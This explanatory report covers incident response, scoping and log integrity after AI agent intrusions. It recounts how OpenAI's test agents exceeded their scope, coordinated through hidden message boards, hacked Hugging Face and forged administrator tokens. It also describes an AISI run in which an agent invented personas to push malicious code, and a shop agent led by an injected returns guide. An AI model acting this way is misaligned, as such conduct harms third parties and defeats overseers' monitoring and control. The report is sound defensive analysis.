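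Late on 4 July, the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it became unavailable. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert the next day, and responders opened a security incident, recorded at 19:50 UTC. They found the unauthorised account and programs that the agents had installed, took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. By early on 6 July they had a rebuilt server running without the shared credential and with the known vulnerable routes blocked. The response was fairly quick once the investigation began, but the responders repaired one flaw in a server without recognising that the agents were coordinating and would look for another flaw.

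OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, an agent reached an outside website, and by that afternoon the agents had a new message board, this time using folder names as messages. The main failure was in understanding, and it resulted partly from the earlier failure to escalate. If the leaders had known about the board in May, they might have asked why the agents were communicating before they restarted the tests. There was also a small warning sign after the repair, when the rebuilt server rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses at 12:56 on 6 July. OpenAI's timeline includes no record of anyone investigating them.

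OpenAI reports no alert of its own between 8 and 13 July, while the agents were breaking into Hugging Face. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "We’re attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." OpenAI had this reasoning available, and chain-of-thought monitors might have flagged it in time. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that such monitors already covered many training runs and most internal coding, but did not run on these tests.

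The alert that started the full investigation came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, six days after the intrusion into Hugging Face ended. It concerned unusual requests to identity systems in OpenAI's research network and had no apparent connection to Hugging Face. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer two days before the alert to find out whether the breach affected OpenAI's data.

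Logging and alerting worked on 19 July, but responders did not begin stopping the active runs until 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of a machine in OpenAI's cloud and created another administrator account.

### Was attention the bottleneck?

These events support the objection that organisations mostly lack attention, not logs. IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) takes a similar view in its title. Before the attack on Hugging Face began, people at OpenAI had noticed trouble in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. The staff on 27 June already knew that agents were using an unauthorised message board, so they didn't need another log to find out. More logs could even make matters worse by leaving analysts less time for each alert, if every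 new record feeds another detector with a 0.1% false alert rate.

The objection is largely right about the decisions made before 8 July, and OpenAI concedes much of it. Its technical report says that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and the post it published the same day says they "should have".

The timeline is incomplete evidence, though, because investigators built it from surviving records and could not include warning signs that left none. OpenAI describes the April file as the "first known instance" of its kind, so there may have been earlier ones. A history compiled this way tends to make inattention look like the main problem even where logging also failed. Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit log, by contrast, had missing entries that even the most attentive reader could not have found.

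Attention also depends on what a record contains and how quickly staff can search it. The alert on 27 June described a port sweep. If it had arrived with a record of the two administrator accounts created the night before, the decision to continue would have been harder to justify. OpenAI can now give the times at which agents created those accounts, so some trace of them survived. It does not say whether responders were unable to search that trace on 27 June, which would make the problem partly one of logging, or did not look, which would make it one of attention.

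### OpenAI's monitoring remedies

OpenAI's repairs suggest that it saw problems of both kinds. It is introducing a common monitoring baseline across its research environments, covering networks, the systems that control permissions, and the systems that create and configure machines. It is also installing more sensors on individual machines to detect unusual programs and attempts to gain higher privileges. Both measures improve what OpenAI can see, which suggests that its existing records were insufficient. This is only moderate evidence, because a company recovering from a public failure has reasons to strengthen everything at once. OpenAI does not identify a particular missing record that delayed its staff.

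It is also adding tripwires, which are decoys that should trigger an alert when something touches them. A typical example is a fake password stored where no legitimate program would look. Tripwires help with the base-rate problem because ordinary work should almost never set them off, but they detect only intruders who touch a decoy.

The largest change to how OpenAI reads its records is wider chain-of-thought monitoring. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now requires it during all reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) and all tests that use tools. For models in its more capable Astra class, OpenAI requires it whenever they use tools. OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

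OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and if the people paged cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is building a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers.

The pause rule may matter more than the speed. On 27 June, the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, a serious alert stops a run unless staff can show that the alert is false. OpenAI is also drawing up a list of behaviours that require escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and is clarifying who may pause a run. If that list had existed in May, the team that saw the message board would have had less to decide for itself.

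If false alerts are common, the rule will often interrupt research. Researchers whose work stops several times a week would press for a higher threshold, which would miss more real incidents. OpenAI has given no figures for false alerts under the new system or for how often staff meet the time limits. Even staff who meet the limits may respond too late in some cases. On 11 July, agents first took secret configuration data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 and posted credentials on their message board 26 minutes later, at 05:04.

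### The UK AI Security Institute's test runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident later that month and disclosed it in August 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise involving seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the exercise, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press for its approval.

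The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI noticed them on the morning of 28 July, up to three days after they occurred, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and AISI ended all the runs and isolated the relevant machines within an hour of the alert.

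That hour compares well with the more than five and a half hours that passed at OpenAI on 19 July before responders began stopping runs. AISI had an easier task, with one exercise to stop and no sign that agents had tried to break into its internal systems. AISI's detection was weaker than its response and depended partly on luck. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosted the project. Its fake identities and messages did not themselves trigger the alert, and they might have continued for longer if the agent had used ordinary internet traffic, which AISI permitted.

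AISI acknowledges that it had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran. It examined the transcripts afterwards with automated scanning and expert review. The base-rate problem does little to justify the lack of live monitoring, because about 8% of the runs contained unsanctioned actions. A detector with the accuracy assumed earlier would have flagged nine of those 10 runs and probably none of the others. Telling permitted hacking from forbidden hacking is harder than that accuracy suggests, but even a 10% false alert rate would have produced only about 11 false alerts across the whole exercise.

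People outside the testing organisations also noticed some of these events. A maintainer of the software project spotted and rejected the malicious code, and Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* reports another case from May, in which OpenAI's agents made about 15,000 edits to a German wiki while using it as a message board. Two outside researchers found the edits by searching the internet, although the article says OpenAI already knew about them. A developer could give outsiders a quick way to report suspicious agents and treat their reports as alerts.

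AISI is now introducing monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions during a run. Blocking avoids waiting for a person to respond, but it makes false alerts more harmful, because an agent that the monitor wrongly stops may fail a task it could have completed. The test would then understate what the model can do.

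## Containing an intrusion: finding out how far it has spread

Poor records make it harder to contain an incident, find out how far it has spread and remove what the attacker left behind, mostly because responders cannot tell when they have finished.

### What responders need to find out

Scoping comes down to five questions.

| Question | Records that answer it | What responders must assume without them |
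|---|---|---|
| How did the attacker get in? | Documents and messages that entered the prompt; requests to servers that outsiders can reach | The way in is still open |
| Which credentials does the attacker have? | Logins; reads from the store that holds passwords and keys | All those within reach |
| Which machines did the attacker reach? | Connections between machines; programs started on each one | Every connected machine |
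| Which data did the attacker read, change or send out? | Database queries and row counts; file changes; outgoing traffic | Everything the credentials could open |
| Is the attacker still present? | New accounts, recent logins, scheduled programs, changes to an agent's memory | Yes |

The right-hand column shows the worst case, and each record lets responders rule out part of it. A search that finds nothing is useful only if the log would have recorded the activity. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, calls such results "bounded findings". If investigators find no bulk copying in the logs they review, data may still have left by a route those logs don't cover.

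When an AI agent oversteps its limits, finding out how far the problem has spread means looking beyond that run. Responders can end the run, but other runs of the same model may be doing the same thing. A hidden instruction can also remain in a document or in the agent's memory after the run ends.

### Counting exposed records and credentials

The shop's chat agent shows how much difference the assumptions make. Suppose the customer database holds 40,000 people's details and key 5520 could open all of them. The database log records that the agent read 312 of them at 10:02:14. Before relying on that figure, the shop has to check other chats, because any customer who asked about returns might have triggered the same hidden instruction. Suppose the altered passage entered the prompt in 14 chats, including this one, and in the other 13 the agent looked up only the customer it was talking to.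 The shop can then write to 312 people instead of all 40,000.

Without the database log, the shop knows only which records the key could open, so it has to presume that the agent read all 40,000 instead of the 312 it did read. If each letter and the resulting questions cost £2, the bill rises from £624 to £80,000, and 39,688 people receive a warning about a leak that did not affect them.

A partial log can be almost as bad as none. The shop must presume the exposure of every record that the log shows the agent reading, plus every record the agent could have read while nothing was logging. With complete logging, that is 312 records. If logging failed for ten minutes and the agent could have read the whole table in that time, it is 40,000 again, even if the log is complete for the rest of the month.

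Other logs can limit how much an intruder could have read during a gap. Suppose a network log shows that the database sent the agent no more than two megabytes in those ten minutes, and each customer's details take up about a kilobyte. The agent then read at most about 2,000 customers' records. The shop still cannot tell whose they were, so it would have to warn every customer, but it could tell them that the agent had read at most about one record in twenty.

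A key with narrower access would have helped more than any of these logs. If each copy of the agent could open only the record of the customer it was talking to, the intrusion could have exposed only a few records, even in the worst case.

The same reasoning applies to credentials. Suppose the shop runs 40 copies of the agent, each with its own key, on a server that can also fetch 25 stored passwords for services such as the courier and the payment company. The logs show that only key 5520 was used for the improper query, that the agent fetched none of the stored passwords, and that it did not paste its own key into the ticket. The shop might replace that one key as a precaution. Without those records, it should replace all 65 credentials, and each replacement can stop a program until someone gives it the new credential.

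The returns guide caused this incident, and any of the forty copies might retrieve it next, so replacing key 5520 would not contain the incident. The shop needs to remove the guide and close the ticket that the supplier can read. Without a record of the documents that entered the prompt, the shop would probably have to switch off all forty copies.

### Does containment depend on records?

The shop's situation suggests a general argument:

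1. Responders need to know an incident's scope to contain it proportionately.
2. They learn its scope from records.
3. Sparse records leave the scope unknown.
4. Therefore, an organisation with sparse records cannot contain an incident proportionately.

The Japan AI Safety Institute uses similar reasoning when it warns about suspending a whole AI system. In one of its examples, an assistant draws on a company's files, one of which contains personal information by mistake. If staff cannot find and isolate that file, they may have to shut down the whole assistant. The institute also mentions that responders may underestimate the scope and contain too little. Its scenarios are hypothetical, so they illustrate how such shutdowns could plausibly happen but not how often they do.

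Responders may not need to know how far an intrusion has spread before containing it, because they can switch everything off. Microsoft recommends something close to this in its guidance on AI incidents, which puts containment before investigation. In the first hour, responders should block inputs they know to be harmful, turn on content filters and restrict access. Over the first 24 hours they should extend those blocks to variants of the attack, and over the following days or weeks fix the cause. Microsoft says an organisation should have at least one containment step it can carry out within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without waiting to learn the cause.

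This is good advice, especially against fast attackers. According to OpenAI, its agents went from running code on part of one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of connected machines) in under 13 hours. Responders who waited to determine the full scope before acting would have faced a much larger intrusion by the time they finished.

The advice is compatible with the first premise, about proportionate containment. Suppose switching off all its agents costs the shop £500 an hour. At first, staff think there is a 10% chance that another copy is leaking data, which would cause £20,000 of harm an hour. The expected harm of leaving the agents on is £2,000 an hour, so the shop should switch them off. Two hours later, staff have removed the guide and found no other improper lookups, and they now put the chance at 1%. The expected harm is now £200 an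 hour, so the agents can go back on. Without the logs, the estimate might stay at 10% and the agents would stay off, so records matter more for deciding to restart a system than for deciding to stop it.

Switching everything off does not recover data that has already left or disable a stolen key that works on somebody else's system, and it can destroy evidence held in memory. It also requires a complete list of what is running, which OpenAI appears to have lacked in July 2026.

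The argument holds only if responders can also act on what they learn. The Japan AI Safety Institute sorts AI systems by whether staff can observe them and whether staff can control them. It associates excessive countermeasures with systems that staff can control but not observe. When staff can observe a system but not control it, they can see a problem but can't intervene. The shop would be in a similar position if it had one switch for all forty copies, because even with a perfect log it could only stop all of them or none. OpenAI is now developing tools to halt tests by workload, type of agent or task, which would give responders more options than a general shutdown.

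An objection to the second premise is that responders may find evidence they did not record themselves. An objection to the third is that a few logs in the right places may give them enough information. Both happened in a 2023 intrusion that did not involve AI.

### Storm-0558 and the logs that cost extra

In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 broke into mailboxes on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and private experts that investigated major incidents, counted 22 affected organisations and more than 500 affected individuals in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board considered the group to be affiliated with the Chinese government.

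The attackers had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. The holder of a signing key can make tokens, which a service accepts as proof that a user has logged in. This key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it work for business and government accounts too.

The US State Department discovered the intrusion when its security staff noticed anomalies on 15 June. The next day, a rule they had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", raised several alerts. The rule relied on MailItemsAccessed, a log of access to mailboxes that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium licence. The State Department had that licence, but few if any of the other victims did.

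This supports the objection to the third premise. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reproduced the attackers' method of extracting email and concluded that they could not have avoided leaving entries in the MailItemsAccessed log. A log at a point that every attacker must pass, such as the shop's database log, can show which data they took even if the organisation records little else. But MailItemsAccessed was not sufficient by itself. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations analysed it in detail. State Department staff investigated their alert even though the rule behind it had raised false alerts before and the activity could have been normal.

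Victims without the log found it harder to work out how far the intrusion had spread. The US Commerce Department learned of the intrusion from Microsoft on 23 June. Microsoft then turned on the premium logging, but it had not collected the earlier data for customers without the licence, so the log covered only new activity. Microsoft first told the department that the attackers had taken its data on 21 June, but audit logs that Microsoft provided later showed access from 6 June. Microsoft shared only some of the logs it held, and the department could not assess the incident completely. The department collected all the affected users' devices and temporarily stopped using the affected mailboxes.

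The British victims also lacked the premium log, so the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) could not verify what Microsoft told it about earlier activity. Microsoft had also misunderstood the attack. Its initial advice led the NCSC to suspect, wrongly, that the attackers were stealing tokens from phones and other devices, so the NCSC spent the first two days of its investigation gathering as many devices as it could from the victims.

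Responders also learned much from evidence the victims had not recorded. The government used a legal order to obtain a copy of the disk from a server the attackers had rented in the United States. The State Department had already found 12 compromised accounts of its own, and it found one more through the disk.

Microsoft learned the scope of the intrusion partly by containing it first, which is another point in favour of its later advice. After Microsoft revoked the stolen key in late June, its own systems no longer signed anything with it, so any further use of the key had to be the attackers'. The attackers kept trying to use it, and their failed attempts helped Microsoft work out how far their access had reached. They also turned almost immediately to phishing (sending deceptive messages to obtain logins), which suggested that the revocation had shut them out.

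The second premise holds in a weaker form. The disk and the failed attempts were records, but not ones the victims had made in advance. An organisation cannot plan on finding such evidence, which in this case required a server within reach of an American legal order and attackers who kept using a key that no longer worked. Waiting for it can also do harm, because the attackers may go on reading email while the compromised environment runs. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the NCSC had to weigh disabling its email environment against leaving it running to study the intrusion and check that the repairs worked.

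Microsoft could not establish from any evidence how or when the attackers had obtained the key. It drew up 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider and a quantum computer able to break its encryption, and was still investigating nine months later. In September 2023, Microsoft wrote that the most probable source was a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. It had found no crash dump containing the key, and did not publicly correct the statement until March 2024. Microsoft gave 15 May as the start of the intrusion, but the board heard that it may have begun earlier, because Microsoft based that date on logs it normally kept for 30 days.

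Because of these gaps, Microsoft did not know how the key had left, and could not be sure that it had closed the route or that the attackers had taken no other keys. It therefore replaced other consumer and business signing keys as well, much as the shop would have to replace 65 credentials instead of one. The third premise is too broad, because sparse records force an organisation to contain more than necessary only when they lack something its next decision depends on. MailItemsAccessed could show whose email the attackers had read, but not where they got the key.

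The board recommended that cloud providers include a minimum standard of audit logs in their services at no extra charge. That would help customers in the Commerce Department's position, but a customer's mailbox log would not have recorded the theft of a key from Microsoft.

### How Hugging Face cut off the agents

Hugging Face combined narrow and broad containment in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the company closed the two routes that let a malicious dataset run code on its machines. It removed the intruder's footholds, rebuilt the compromised machines and tightened the rules on what its clusters would run. It revoked and replaced the credentials it knew to be affected, then began replacing other secrets more broadly as a precaution.

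The broader replacement was reasonable given what the agents had taken. According to OpenAI, they obtained production database credentials, three kinds of token for the company's messaging platform, a private key for its code repositories, a cloud account key and dozens of keys for outside services. They also took a key to Hugging Face's private network and used it on 12 July to connect an outside machine to that network. Revoking such a key does not necessarily disconnect machines that have already joined, so responders need to identify those machines.

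On 16 July, Hugging Face was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customers' data, and it advised all users to replace their access tokens. According to the company's final summary, quoted by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the agents accessed only five datasets of customer content, apparently connected to the hacking tests they were trying to pass. The only customer records they read were operational metadata about search queries.

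The general advice was not excessive, because the agents had used tokens that some users had accidentally published, and replacing a token usually takes a user only a few minutes. Broad containment is easier to justify when each step takes little effort.

Hugging Face could be this precise partly because it had evidence from outside its own systems. The agents had taken over another organisation's test application, hosted by the cloud company Modal, and used it as a base for the attack. While working to stop the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that base, and it later matched them with its own platform logs to reconstruct the attack. This was partly luck, as with Storm-0558's rented server, because an intruder who erased the logs on the outside machine would have left Hugging Face with only its own records.

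### OpenAI's containment from 19 to 29 July

OpenAI had to contain agents inside its own research systems. It took most of the steps below within a day or so of the 19 July alert, but needed ten days to finish shutting down the models.

| Date | Containment steps |
|---|---|
| 19 July | Began stopping the active ExploitGym runs and disabling the test |
| 20 July | Ended six pods (groups of programs that a cluster runs together) that agents had created; disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents used for messages; removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created; blocked all new ExploitGym runs; cut network access |
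| 23 July | Reported all workloads using the main research model's family shut down; locked the model files |
| 25 July | Stopped all training and use of the main research model and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | Shut down another saved version from the same family, which had seen little use |

The early steps on 20 July were targeted and depended on records. To remove 22 administrator accounts without locking out its own staff, OpenAI had to know which accounts the agents had created. According to OpenAI's timeline, agent-created pods and storage volumes were deleted at 17:11 on 19 July, 26 minutes before responders began stopping the runs. OpenAI does not say who deleted them, but the timing suggests that the agents did. A responder who listed the active pods at 17:37 would have missed the deleted ones, but a log of pod creation would still include them.

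Other steps were much broader. OpenAI initially blocked all outbound network access from the affected research workloads and later removed Artifactory from that environment. It also began rebuilding the compromised cluster, a database and the storage systems. Missing records may have contributed to this broad response, but narrower repairs had also already failed. On 5 and 6 July OpenAI had fixed the specific weaknesses it knew about, and agents were back on the internet by 8 July. Even with a complete log of past activity, OpenAI could not have known which flaw the agents would find next.

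The last three rows of the table show why a total shutdown is difficult. OpenAI reported that all workloads from the model family were shut down by 23 July, yet it stopped training and use of the main model and its derivatives on 25 July and found another version on 29 July. It does not explain the overlap between the first two actions or connect the last version to any further harm, but at least one model in the family remained available for six days after the reported shutdown. A reliable inventory of model versions and where each was running would have let OpenAI check its claim on the day it made it.

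OpenAI also had to find out which of its own credentials had been exposed. The 956 secrets that agents read on 19 July included Artifactory's master keys and credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The exact count suggests that OpenAI had a record of what the agents read. If so, it could replace those secrets without having to treat every secret in the store as compromised. OpenAI does not say how many secrets the store held or how many it replaced.

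In another part of the incident, from 9 July, agents attacked Artifactory's cache and replaced a trusted software image (a packaged program ready to run) with one they controlled. OpenAI confirmed the replacement but found no evidence that any other workload downloaded or ran the false image. How reassuring this is depends on whether OpenAI's systems recorded every download.

### How two companies discovered that they had one incident

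On 20 July, OpenAI's responders were examining files from a customer's account at a company that stores software packages, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The customer's password had leaked publicly, and between 9 and 13 July the agents had used the account to store stolen credentials and programs for carrying out attacks. The responders preserved the files before removing them from public view, and found Hugging Face credentials among them.

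OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own intrusion. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, presents this reply as the moment when OpenAI realised it was responsible. OpenAI's written report says only that the match raised the possibility of a single incident.

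The caution is justified because two unrelated attackers can find the same leaked credential, and the agents had found 14 working Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset on 10 July. But Hugging Face's investigation had also found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account. An unrelated attacker would have had little reason to involve either, and the three matches together are hard to explain by coincidence.

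Neither company could have made the connection from its own records. OpenAI knew that its agents had misbehaved and that someone had stolen credentials from Hugging Face, while Hugging Face knew about the attack but not who was running it. They could match their records because both had kept exact identifiers. If Hugging Face had recorded only that an outside server received its data, or if OpenAI had deleted the files from the Organization 1 account without preserving them, they would have had much less to match.

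The companies might have made the connection sooner. OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, had been in touch with the company on 17 July. If Hugging Face already had the server's name by then and had mentioned it, OpenAI could have started looking two days before its own alert. The date when Hugging Face first noticed the name is not public. Sharing the name with OpenAI would have carried little risk, but a victim often cannot tell which of its customers is the source of an attack.

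Before the match, OpenAI's responders were dealing with an intrusion into the company's research systems that appeared to have begun with a test. They now also had to find out what the agents had done to other organisations, and OpenAI's infrastructure logs might cover only part of that activity.

### The keys left behind

Eradication can fail even when responders remove every malicious program, because a stolen key still works. On 13 July, agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory, took its token-signing key and forged an administrator's token. They left key material, the means to decrypt it and token-forging code in parts of Artifactory's cache that anyone on the network could read without logging in.

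On 19 July, agents in a separate test run found these files. These agents ran on a different unreleased model, which OpenAI describes as part of the same family as its forthcoming Astra model but with different later training. They decrypted the key and forged a new administrator token, which Artifactory accepted, so they reached the same level of access as the earlier agents in fewer steps.

OpenAI had rebuilt Artifactory on 6 July, a week before the theft, and it reports no alert about the theft itself. It could not clean up after an intrusion it had not noticed. To eradicate the intrusion, OpenAI would have had to replace the signing key and make Artifactory reject everything signed with the old one. Deleting administrator accounts would not have helped, since anyone with the key could forge another token.

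Storm-0558 relied on the same property of signing keys. Microsoft had planned to retire its 2016 key in March 2021 but delayed. Later that year it stopped replacing such keys after the manual process led to a large cloud outage. It had no alert for old keys that were still active. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing its keys or had set up such an alert. Regular replacement limits the damage from undetected thefts, so it is a useful fallback where logs are sparse.

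A system that logs every token it issues can check the tokens in use against that list, and any that are missing from it are probably forgeries. This check could have detected the attack of 13 July, provided the agents could not alter the list. It would not have caught the attack of 26 June, because the agents tricked Artifactory into issuing a genuine administrator token.

More kinds of leftover material also matter when the intruders are AI agents. A malware scanner may ignore notes on how to break into a server, because they are not malicious software. A human attacker's forgotten notes are dangerous mainly if another attacker finds them. OpenAI's agents routinely searched their surroundings for anything that might help with a task, so one run could start from a note left by another. Responders therefore have to look for instructions, credentials and working code in every shared place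 that later agents can read, including caches, folder names and outside accounts. OpenAI removed Artifactory from the research environment, so it did not have to find every such file on that server, but copies elsewhere would need a separate search.

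## Whether a log can be trusted

OpenAI's responders had to use records to work out which administrator accounts the agents had created. By then, the agents had administrator rights on several OpenAI systems. An intruder with such rights can often edit or delete logs, so responders need to know how far they can trust the logs.

A trustworthy log has three properties. It is complete if every event it should cover has an entry. It was true when written if each entry described its event correctly at the time. It has integrity if nobody has changed or removed an entry since. Suppose the shop's agent ran two database queries one morning, the first for one customer and the second for 312 customers. The table shows three possible histories of the log, each with only one of these properties.

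| What happened to the log | Complete | True when written | Unchanged since |
|---|---|---|---|
| It recorded both queries, but a fault entered the second as 0 rows, and someone later changed the time of the first | Yes | No | No |
| It recorded only the second query, correctly, and someone later changed 312 to 12 | No | Yes | No |
| It recorded only the second query, wrongly as 0 rows, and nobody has touched it | No | No | Yes |

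Cryptography mostly helps against tampering. Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit log had gaps in 2025 that no check for tampering would have found, and nobody is known to have tampered with the log.

### How a hash chain reveals a change

A good hash function makes it practically impossible to find two texts with the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it:

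h_i = H(h_(i−1) ∥ e_i)

Here H is the hash function, e_i is the text of entry i, and ∥ joins two pieces of text end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value h_0, such as a row of zeros. In the four-entry log below, an intruder has changed "312 rows" to "1 row" in the second entry. The hashes are invented and only four characters long. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters.

| i | Original entry | Stored hash | Hash recomputed after the change |
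|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:12, returns guide version 7 enters the prompt | 3f9a | 3f9a |
| 2 | 10:02:14, "support-agent" reads 312 rows | b207 | 06d1 |
| 3 | 10:02:17, "support-agent" writes 312 rows to a ticket | 51ce | c97b |
| 4 | 10:02:19, reply goes to customer 88213 | e84d | 2a38 |

To check the log, the shop starts from h_0 and recomputes each hash in turn. The first matches. The second comes out as 06d1, but the log holds b207, so the shop knows something is wrong at entry 2.

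The intruder might overwrite the stored b207 with 06d1. The mismatch then moves to entry 3, because the stored 51ce was computed from b207. If the intruder corrects that hash too, the mismatch moves to entry 4. Anyone can run the hash function, so an intruder who can write to the file can recompute all three hashes in a fraction of a second, and the altered log then passes the check.

### Keeping the latest hash out of reach

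The shop can still catch this intruder if it has a copy of the original log's last hash, e84d, on a machine the intruder cannot reach. The altered log ends in 2a38, which doesn't match. The saved hash is enough to reveal a change anywhere in the log because it depends on every entry before it.

The outside copy also shows when entries are missing from the end of the log. If the intruder deletes entries 3 and 4, the log no longer contains any record of the ticket that a supplier could read. The first two entries still form a valid chain, so recomputing the hashes would not reveal the deletion. Someone who holds e84d, or who knows that the log had four entries, would notice it.

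With the plain chain in Ojewale and colleagues' library, an intruder who can write to the file can alter or truncate the trail and leave a chain that replays correctly. Their claim that auditors can replay the chain to confirm that nobody has done so is therefore too strong. They also suggest anchoring the log with an external timestamping service, which would supply the outside copy that the plain chain lacks.

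The log is also safer if the shop sends out the latest hash more often. If it sends one every hour, on the hour, and an intruder takes over at 10:50, the intruder can rewrite the last 50 minutes of entries unnoticed. Sending one every minute reduces this to at most a minute.

Some machines can't make contact that often. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a way to protect the entries that such a machine wrote before an intruder took it over, using little computation. The logging machine and a trusted machine start with a shared secret key. For each new entry, the logging machine uses the key to compute a code for the latest hash in the chain. Nobody without the key can reproduce this code. The logging machine then replaces the key with the key's own hash and destroys the old key. Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so an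 intruder who arrives after entry 1,000 finds the key for entry 1,001 but cannot recover the earlier ones. The trusted machine keeps the first key, so it can derive the others and check the log.

When the log ends, the machine writes a closing entry and destroys its last key. An intruder who arrives later cannot shorten the log and write a new closing entry, so a log without a valid closing entry is suspect. The scheme also encrypts each entry with a key derived from the secret. The trusted machine can release the keys for some types of entry and withhold others. A shop could use this to let a reviewer read its agent's tool calls but not the customers' messages.

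Schneier and Kelsey say that nothing protects entries written after an intruder takes control, and that cryptography can reveal a deletion but not prevent it. Preventing deletion requires a medium that nobody can erase, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. They also say that a machine with a fast, reliable connection to a trusted one should simply send each entry there as it writes it. Servers that run models usually have such a connection, so sending entries to a trusted machine is the better first step for most operators.

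### Merkle trees

Checking one entry in a long hash chain can require recomputing millions of hashes. A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter. The system hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until a single hash remains.

To prove that entry 2 belongs to the four-entry log, the system supplies the hash of entry 1 and the combined hash of entries 3 and 4. The person checking hashes entry 2, combines the result with each of these in turn, and compares the outcome with a trusted copy of the top hash. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, because 2^20 is 1,048,576.

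Crosby and Wallach (2009) built a prototype log on this principle in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*. They estimate that proving a log of 80 million events contains a given event might take 800 megabytes of data with a hash chain, while their prototype needed three kilobytes. The prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or about 150 million a day, so processing load is a weak reason to do without such a log. Ready-made software such as Trillian, described in transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures*, is also available.

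Crosby and Wallach assume that whoever runs the log may be tampering with it. This assumption suits a company that rents its model from a provider, because the provider holds the model server's log. The provider could publish the log's top hash every day. Months later, the company could request its own entries, each with a proof that it is consistent with a published hash. The proofs would reveal only hashes of other customers' data.

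The shop would also need proof that each day's log extends the previous day's. Otherwise the provider could rewrite the history from an earlier point. Customers would have to compare the top hashes they received, in case the provider gave them different ones. Even a good data structure exposes tampering only if someone makes these checks.

### False entries and independent records

Cryptographic audit logs preserve a false entry as faithfully as a true one. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces a message in which Kelsey himself says that these logs work only if the logging machine is honest when it writes them.

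Suppose an intruder controls the server that runs the shop's agent and makes it record "1 row" when the agent reads 312. The hash chain can't detect this, because the entry was false when it was written. But the database runs on another machine, and its own log records 312 rows. The network log shows about 312 kilobytes leaving the database, far more than one customer's details would take up. The investigator should believe these two records over the server's, because the intruder did not control the machines that made them.

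Comparing records can also reveal missing entries. If the agent's log lists 14 queries in an hour and the database's log lists 15, the agent's log is missing one query. A hash chain cannot reveal this, since the missing entry was never part of the chain. Counting entries takes so little work that teams can do it every day, before anyone suspects an incident.

The records have to come from separate sources. A dashboard that draws its figures from the agent's transcript will always agree with the transcript, so it adds no evidence. Separate logs under shared control are not much better. Suppose an intruder has a 10% chance of gaining control of each of three logs. The chance of controlling all three is 0.1% if each requires an independent break-in, but 10% if one administrator's password opens them all.

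The match between OpenAI's and Hugging Face's records in July 2026 was strong evidence because someone would have had to plant the same details in both companies' records to fake it.

### Clocks, storage and write access

Investigators can put events from different machines in order only if the clocks' combined error is smaller than the gap between the events. Some of the agent's steps in the shop's case are one second apart, so each clock has to be within half a second of the correct time. Machines that regularly synchronise with a common time source can normally stay well within that limit. They should also log each correction, so that an investigator can adjust the times if a clock has drifted.

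Hashes can establish some of the order of entries without clocks. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that machines periodically record each other's latest hash. If the database's log contains the agent server's hash, every entry that hash covers must be older than the database's next entry. Anyone who wanted to change those older entries undetected would also have to change the database's log.

Logs should go to a separate system with its own administrators and credentials, so that a break-in on the agent's server does not also give access to the logs. The keys to the logging and monitoring systems should be kept separate too, because OpenAI's agents found such keys among the secrets they read on 19 July.

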